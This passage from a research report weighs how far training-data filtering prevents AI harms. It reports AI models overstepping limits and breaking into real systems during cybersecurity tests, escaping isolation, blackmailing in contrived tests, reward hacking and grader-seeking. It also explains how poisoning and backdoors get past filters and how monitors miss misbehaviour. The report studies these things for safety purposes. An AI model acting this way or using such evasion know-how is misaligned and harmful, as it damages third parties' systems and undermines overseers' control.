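
| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
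|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

In the last two rows, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so the effect does not require a common origin. But it is usually tiny without one.

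In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to pass on a harmful trait, a tendency to cheat, from a teacher model to its students. The teacher played chess against an engine that it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers altered the teacher's activations so that it tried to hack every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to hack 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers.

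The chess students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. A developer can get these probabilities from its own models but not from text collected from the web. In another experiment, a student learned from text alone. A teacher skilled at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and training on the answers raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

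That result could matter for O'Brien's proposal to train a general model and a specialist model from a shared base. If the developer later trained the general model on the specialist's answers, it might gain some of the specialist's ability, even if a filter had removed every answer about dangerous biology. But the student model already had a weak ability to count letters, and a laboratory protocol that a model has never learned may not transfer in the same way.

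Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artefact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and weakened when they changed the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without one. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

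The effect does not require number lists either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher faithfully paraphrased ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about other subjects and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

### When removing examples leaves the behaviour in place

Developers also filter supervised post-training data by removing answers that show an unwanted behaviour. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that this works surprisingly poorly. They studied three behaviours in Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

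To find the source of these behaviours, they fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They kept the prompts the same and varied which model had written the answers. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro still doubted the date and blackmailed. Both behaviours largely disappeared when they used Olmo's original answers, which models from two other companies had written.

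Engels and Nanda then looked for smaller sets of prompts that mattered. They picked the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date to study doubts about the date, and the 540 for which either set included role-play to study blackmail. The same pattern held for both behaviours.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
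| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

The last row corresponds to filtering. When a developer deletes examples, the model still has to act in those situations, and it generalises from the answers that remain. Gemini's other answers may contain milder versions of the behaviour, or may simply fit the same character. Replacing the examples gives the model a different way to act. Blackmail was especially hard to prevent. It became more common even when Gemini wrote the answers to just 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the total, and other models wrote the rest.

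Engels and Nanda take their results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' exceptions mean this argument is not conclusive, but such weak transfer is unlikely to explain effects this clear. Unlike the other two traits, the distress fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, so using a different model to write them would not have fixed it.

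### Narrow examples with broad effects

A small set of flawed examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, according to the blog post *Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Tice and colleagues' models also gave harmful answers after training on bad medical or financial advice.

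*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* favours an explanation based on the many characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. On this account, post-training selects one of them as the assistant, and each training example is evidence about which one. An assistant that provides insecure code without warning the user is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so training on such examples makes the model more malicious in general.

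A filter for hateful or violent text would pass insecure code, because it looks like ordinary programming. A security scanner might catch it, but the developer would first have to suspect that flawed code could affect how the model answers questions about philosophy or politics. Anthropic tested how well a safety screen catches data designed to get past it. For *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. Ordinary datasets aren't written to evade a screen, so the result is weak evidence of how often harmless-looking data misaligns a model by accident.

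### Clean data that strengthens poison

Poisoning means planting training examples that give a model a behaviour the attacker chose. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the poison instead of diluting it.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this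 effect.

The likely reason is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with the trait. Training tends to link the trait to the task, the larger feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

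L = 1 / (1 + c/n(p) + c/(a + q × n(c)))

L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n(p) and n(c), and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples but stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated.

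The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion used to judge its work. Each example came with an "inoculation prompt", a system prompt that openly asks for this behaviour so that the model will not learn to do it unasked. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one.

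Replacing the honest answers with mathematics problems removed the effect, while replacing them with general instructions weakened it to 9.7%. These percentages are each run's peak, so they somewhat overstate the behaviour of a finished model. The language-model experiments also covered only fine-tuning, on two small models and with poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. Still, a developer who tested the reward-hacking examples separately would have found almost nothing wrong. Testing a model trained on the final mixture, including under the prompts used in training, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

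### Why high recall does not stop poisoning

A small number of poisoned documents can compromise a model even when the training corpus is large. According to a summary by Clarke and colleagues, Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data surrounds them. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 is 0.00025%.

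Recall is a percentage, so it limits the share of unwanted documents that a filter misses but not their number:

surviving documents = planted documents × (1 − recall)

| Recall | Documents an attacker must plant for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 830 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 98% | 12,500 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

Better recall forces the attacker to plant more documents, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because the developer doesn't know how many have been planted. The table also assumes that the filter catches poisoned documents as reliably as it catches the documents in its test set. An attacker can add a trigger phrase to documents about gardening, and a classifier for weapons knowledge would remove almost none of them, whatever its recall on weapons documents. If Souly and colleagues' finding holds at larger scales, a larger corpus doesn't help either, because the attacker needs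 no more documents than before and the developer has more text to check.

The share of poisoned data does matter in some kinds of training. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, which found that poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used in post-training failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to teach Qwen3-8B the German backdoor. The effect weakened when poisoned examples were so rare that training batches contained fewer than one on average.

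### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores a grader gives its answers, so there may be no harmful document to remove. A model can score well on many different tasks by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even when the user or developer wants something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

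In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model is reward-seeking, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion should break the promise more often.

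| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as the choice of quotation mark. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. Training a model specifically to cheat had an even clearer effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b.

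Reinforcement learning does not have this effect in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but warned against applying this to other companies' models. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released product would have had, so they are a poor guide to one.

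A mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) may help explain the differences. It describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it against several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks. For example, if a developer splits 10,000 training episodes evenly among ten tasks, a trick that works in only one task has up to 1,000 chances to earn a reward, but this falls to ten if there are 1,000 tasks. Guessing what the grader wants could earn a reward in all 10,000 episodes in either case. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

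Earlier training data still matters, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Geodesic, a research group, uses another toy model to illustrate how training can widen the gap between behaviours that are common at the start and rarer ones. Tice and colleagues showed that adding accounts of well-behaved AIs to pretraining text can change a model's starting behaviour. No one yet knows whether such a change would limit reward-seeking in a long reinforcement-learning run.

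### Curation beyond content filters

Supporters of dataset curation can reply that these cases show the limits of judging items by their content, and that developers can still control what a model trains on in other ways. A developer can trace a behaviour to its source, choose a different model to write the data, or change the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

Tracing has worked on a small scale. By swapping answers and retraining, Engels and Nanda narrowed two behaviours down to between 5% and 7% of the prompts. However, they chose which prompts to test by guesswork, and each guess required more training runs. They still don't know which features of the answers pass the behaviour on. Standard methods for attributing behaviour to training data estimate what would happen if a few examples were missing. These estimates are little help when many different subsets could each produce the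 behaviour, as seems to be true of blackmail. For subliminal learning, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer of traits without harming performance on the intended task. The traits in its eight new test tasks are preferences for animals, which may be easier to detect than a tendency to cheat.

Replacing the source model has the most direct evidence, since it removed two of the three behaviours in Gemini 3 Flash. The alternative answers came from less capable models, so the trained model may have been too weak to think of blackmail. It did notice the opportunity slightly less often, but when it did notice, it was the least likely to act. The trained models also tended to pick up the habits of whichever model wrote their answers, so a developer has to test the new source too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends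 recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Clarke and colleagues suggest but have not tested removing templates and tags that identify the source before mixing data, so that they cannot become triggers.

Developers have begun to curate training environments as well. Moonshot removed hacking tasks from the reinforcement learning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it did so to limit the model's capabilities. After its models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. It added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

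Some experiments support adding training environments that reward good conduct. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved results on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results on gpt-oss-20b, including in subject areas the training had not covered. Results were much weaker on two other models, perhaps because the synthetic data was not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

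Improving the training environments may not remove reward-seeking. If every grader rewarded exactly what the developer wanted, a reward-seeker would score as well as a model with good intentions, so training would not favour either one. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that widening the range of training tasks will solve the problem alone, and van der Weij and colleagues' prediction suggests that a wider range could make reward-seeking more common. Even after correcting every faulty grader, a developer would need a test like the one on o3 to find out whether the model behaves well only because it expects a reward.

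## Harms that depend on how models are used and supervised

Some harms depend less on what a model has learned than on what people ask it to do, which systems it can access and who monitors it. To prevent such a harm by filtering training data, a developer would have to identify text whose removal would prevent the harm without defeating the product's purpose. In four cases from 2026, filtering would mostly not have achieved this.

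### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during capture-the-flag tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is standard in such tests.

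- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to an unrelated organisation.
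- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, without success, because Anthropic had also misconfigured the software running the test. It then took over an outside organisation's machine with a password it found in a file.

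The configuration error was the immediate cause. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But many useful agents need internet access, so isolation is not a general remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

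The models' judgement also failed. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic no longer took those statements at face value. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the model classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

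The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. It accessed the company's system in 69% of replays, in 23% when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator forbade it.

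The damage also required hacking ability, so a developer could in principle have removed text about hacking. But the tests existed to measure that ability, and defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot filtered its training data. Some important steps in the incidents, such as finding a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, took little specialist knowledge.

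It is harder to identify text that a developer could remove to improve the models' judgement. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training but found no definitive one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. It was right about the websites, but a model that learns to assume its surroundings are simulated when it is unsure may do the same on the real internet. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of those tasks. However, the behaviour became less common during training, so the tasks do not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

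The evidence for adding training tasks is stronger. Anthropic had tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it could not finish, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable. It now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while a version trained from the same intermediate point with more of these tasks averaged 2.8.

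Better supervision could have stopped the attacks regardless of what the training data contained. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it tested. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about half when the researchers hid that reasoning.

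### Teams that behave worse than their members

In the break-ins, each model worked alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents sharing a task with a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500:

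(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how much safety to give up. The standard team had a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents. Programs built by a Mythos Preview team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs built by a single Mythos Preview agent.

The researchers attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the standard team across five Claude models, and how much of that improvement remained after adjusting statistically for those three behaviours.

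| Arrangement | Improvement in share of cases caught | Improvement left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a coding agent with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the manager shared with everyone. It probably worked by making each agent more cautious, and it did not make them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Group chat helped some models, but its average gain could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers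 to look for safety problems.

Pretraining data cannot explain the difference between a team and a single agent, because both ran on the same weights. A filter would also have no obvious text to remove. Removing medical text would make the program worse at recognising sepsis, and developers usually want agents to stay within an assigned task. Post-training examples might teach agents to report problems outside their own part of the work, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this.

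Their other results were less clear-cut. Teams again did worse than single agents when asked to build a news recommender without spreading misinformation, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. The researchers tested only Anthropic models and deliberately made the goals in the two programming tasks conflict, so the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

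### Alleged harm to vulnerable users

On 14 October 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, coaches users to harm themselves and helps them plan violence. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and want courts to order changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Its attorney general alleged that they had ignored internal and external safety warnings, according to PBS.

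OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing parental controls, break reminders and "age-appropriate model protections", and said that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. Its reply to Florida, in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), also mentioned a tool that predicts a user's age. Users whose age is uncertain get the more protective version by default.

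If the allegations are true, some of the harm might depend on training text. A developer could remove detailed descriptions of suicide methods and forum posts that encourage self-harm, which might make a model less able to supply a method. But much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary pharmacology, which a parent may need after a child swallows the wrong tablets. Removing medical text would be a poor way to prevent dangerous medical advice, as the botulism answer from Rathi and Radford's filtered model showed.

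Excessive agreeableness probably has more to do with post-training, where a model learns which answers people or graders prefer. Developers can curate that data, though Engels and Nanda's results suggest replacing bad examples rather than only deleting them. Developers would need examples of a model disagreeing with a delusion or urging someone to get help, and they would have to make sure later training did not reward flattery again.

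Other parts of the complaints concern matters that no training set controls. A frank description of an overdose may be suitable for a nurse and dangerous for a distressed 14-year-old, and both may ask the model the same question. The right response depends on age checks, the conversation history, and whether the service can alert a parent or direct the user to a person. A developer also has to decide how to respond when it learns that conversations are going wrong, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update. The claim that OpenAI misled consumers depends on what the company knew and what it told them.

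### Influence campaigns built from ordinary writing

The fourth case is deliberate misuse. Filtering addresses this kind of harm most directly when the user lacks technical knowledge. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian influence campaigns whose operators mainly wanted help with writing.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and script audio recordings, but mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT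 for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they said they had impersonated an educational authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis. One such event did take place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

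The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention.

These campaigns used the same model abilities that a translator, a press officer or a student writing in a second language would use. A developer could filter out known propaganda, but the model could still improve someone else's draft of an article. Similarly, a script that posts propaganda to many accounts may differ from a shop's marketing script only in the text it posts. Filtering out enough text to prevent either use would leave the model unable to write or program.

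OpenAI noted that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. But Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to produce articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

A single request to edit an article reveals little, but OpenAI could see that the same accounts used several false identities, and it could read the operators' own descriptions of their work. It banned the accounts. Linvill said that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have had those records.

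### When less capability limits the damage

Supporters of filtering can reply that judgement and supervision will sometimes fail, and that a less capable model will do less damage when that happens. For example, a model that cannot write an exploit cannot use one, even if it misjudges its situation and nobody is supervising it.

This is a good argument when the deployment does not need the dangerous ability. An agent that sorts hospital records does not need knowledge of how to break into servers. If a configuration error connected it to the internet, not having that knowledge could limit what it did there. A developer with one general model cannot remove the knowledge for some customers and keep it for others, but O'Brien's two-model proposal or GRAM's removable modules might allow this.

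The argument does not imply that less capable models misbehave less often. Anthropic simulated parts of the break-ins, and separately gave models non-security coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them.

| Model | Severely harmful act in simulated capture-the-flag test | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
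| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models and never tried to escape, while the much weaker Sonnet 4.6 tried most often. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking, and the models were right whenever they concluded that a test was simulated. Still, the results suggest that training affects a model's willingness to cross a boundary separately from its ability to do so. The table does not measure how much damage each model could have done on a real network, which is where a lack of hacking knowledge would matter.

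Removing an ability could even lead a model to show bad judgement more often. In three of the four real incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it failed to solve the task or lost its target. A filtered model would fail at more tasks, so it might look for a way around its limits more often unless its training also taught it to stop when it fails.

Greater capability did not have a consistent effect among the agent teams. On the sepsis task, the gap between team and single agent was largest for Mythos Preview and only about one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A weaker model may also do harm through ignorance. In sepsis triage, a program built with less medical knowledge can miss patients even if every agent that built it took full responsibility for the result.

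## How much a filter adds when other safeguards are in place

Developers seldom rely on a data filter alone, so its value depends on what their other safeguards miss. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several safeguards against the same failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard with holes, and an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up.

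GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) groups current safeguards into five practices on three levels. Pretraining data filtering and post-training change the model, while monitoring and access control govern its use. The fifth practice, evaluation before release, informs decisions about release and the design of the other safeguards. It can be used to estimate how many attacks the other four would let through, but it doesn't block attacks itself.

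### What each layer is worth

If each layer misses a certain share of attacks, and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is the product of those shares:

P = m(1) × m(2) × … × m(n)

Ten independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 10 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives a way to work this out.

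Suppose a closed model's refusal training fails on 20% of harmful attempts, and a deployment classifier misses 5% of those. Then 1% of attempts succeed. If a data filter leaves the model able to help with only 70% of the attempts that get past both safeguards, the success rate falls to 0.7%. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Situation | Refusal fails | Classifier misses | Attempts that succeed without a filter | Attempts that succeed with a filter |
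|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, layers working | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Closed model, classifier weak against the same attacks | 20% | 50% | 10% | 7% |
| Closed model, classifier switched off | 20% | 100% | 20% | 14% |
| Open weights, other layers removed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Open weights, knowledge restored by fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The filter prevents 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, until fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. That is three in every 1,000 attempts when the other safeguards work, and 300 in every 1,000 when they have been removed. A filter therefore adds most to an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the other safeguards, but they can also try to undo the filter by fine-tuning.

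*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that models trained on genetic or protein sequences cannot refuse a request because they have no representation of the user's intent. It ranks access control as the most important safeguard for these models, since a developer's control over access determines whether the later safeguards can be enforced. Once anyone can download such a model, a filter may be the only technical safeguard left, and a small amount of fine-tuning can undo it.

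The table also assumes that each attacker tries once. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%. In the invented example, an attacker with a 1% chance of getting past both refusal and the classifier on each attempt has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts at a task.

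Repeated attempts do not help if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If the filter has removed what the model needs for 30% of tasks, the success rate after 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 44%. That is a reduction of 19 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a single attempt. The filter could matter even more in a project that needs many answers. If a project needs ten, and the model has an independent 70% chance of being able to supply each one, it can supply all ten only about 3% of the time.

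Both calculations overstate the filter's benefit because they assume that an attacker can't get the missing information elsewhere. The redundancy argument is, in effect, that search tools raise the 70% to nearly 100%, which would remove the filter's benefit from every row of the table.

### When layers fail together

The second row of the table shows that defence in depth is weaker when one attack can defeat several layers. An attacker who disguises a dangerous question as computer code may get past both the model's refusal training and the classifier. Multiplying the two layers' average failure rates would then greatly underestimate the attack's success rate.

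Tests suggest that such shared failures are common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested seven jailbreak defences and found that in all 15 measurable pairs, the two defences tended to fail together. This may be partly because some requests are difficult for any defence, since the link between most pairs disappeared when the researchers took difficulty into account. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) adds that testers need to send the same prompt to every defence, because attacking each one separately doesn't measure how often a single prompt beats several of them.

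Language models may also share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that found that different models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. This matters when one language model guards another, and when a language model labels the examples used to train a data filter.

None of the seven defences in the experiment was a pretraining filter, so it is unclear how often a filter and a classifier fail together. Their failures could be partly independent, because the filter acts months before the classifier and an attacker's choice of words cannot change what the model learned. But if both are built from the same written definition of dangerous knowledge, they will both miss whatever it leaves out. If the model can therefore help with 95% of the attempts that get past the classifier, instead of 70%, the filter lowers the success rate only from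 1% to 0.95%.

A single event can also remove several safeguards at once. For example, if someone stole a closed model's weights, the filter could be the only safeguard left. Anthropic's security standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process its models' weights, and *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* questions that decision.

### The layers OpenAI relies on

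OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's four layers of defence: aligning the model, sandboxing it, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring. OpenAI changes how much weight it gives each layer as a model moves from research to release. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
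|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Data filtering is not one of the four layers. OpenAI may still filter its data, but its public case, like Anthropic's, does not depend on filtering.

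Safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same component. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the model used an internal service for fetching software packages both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate.

In September, an agent used a misconfigured address-lookup service to send questions from its training environment to an outside chatbot. Another layer, the monitoring system, detected this within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then added blocks at two independent layers.

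A pretraining filter would be in effect at all three stages, including research, when a model has not finished its safety training. OpenAI considers alignment alone too unreliable to prevent harm at that stage. But in both incidents the danger was that a model would escape, and removing text about pathogens would not have helped. Removing text about hacking might have helped, although Moonshot's experience suggests that a model that is good at programming will still be fairly good at hacking.

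A filter for biology would be more relevant to external release. OpenAI already restricts Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to vetted users. Rosalind resembles the specialist model in O'Brien's two-model proposal, but the proposal would also require a general model that had never learned the restricted material.

### Cost, repair and the burden on users

The layers also differ in what they cost and how quickly a developer can correct them.

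| Safeguard | Computing cost | Correcting a mistake | Burden on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Small, mostly before pretraining | Retrain to remove more, or train further to restore knowledge | Missing or wrong answers |
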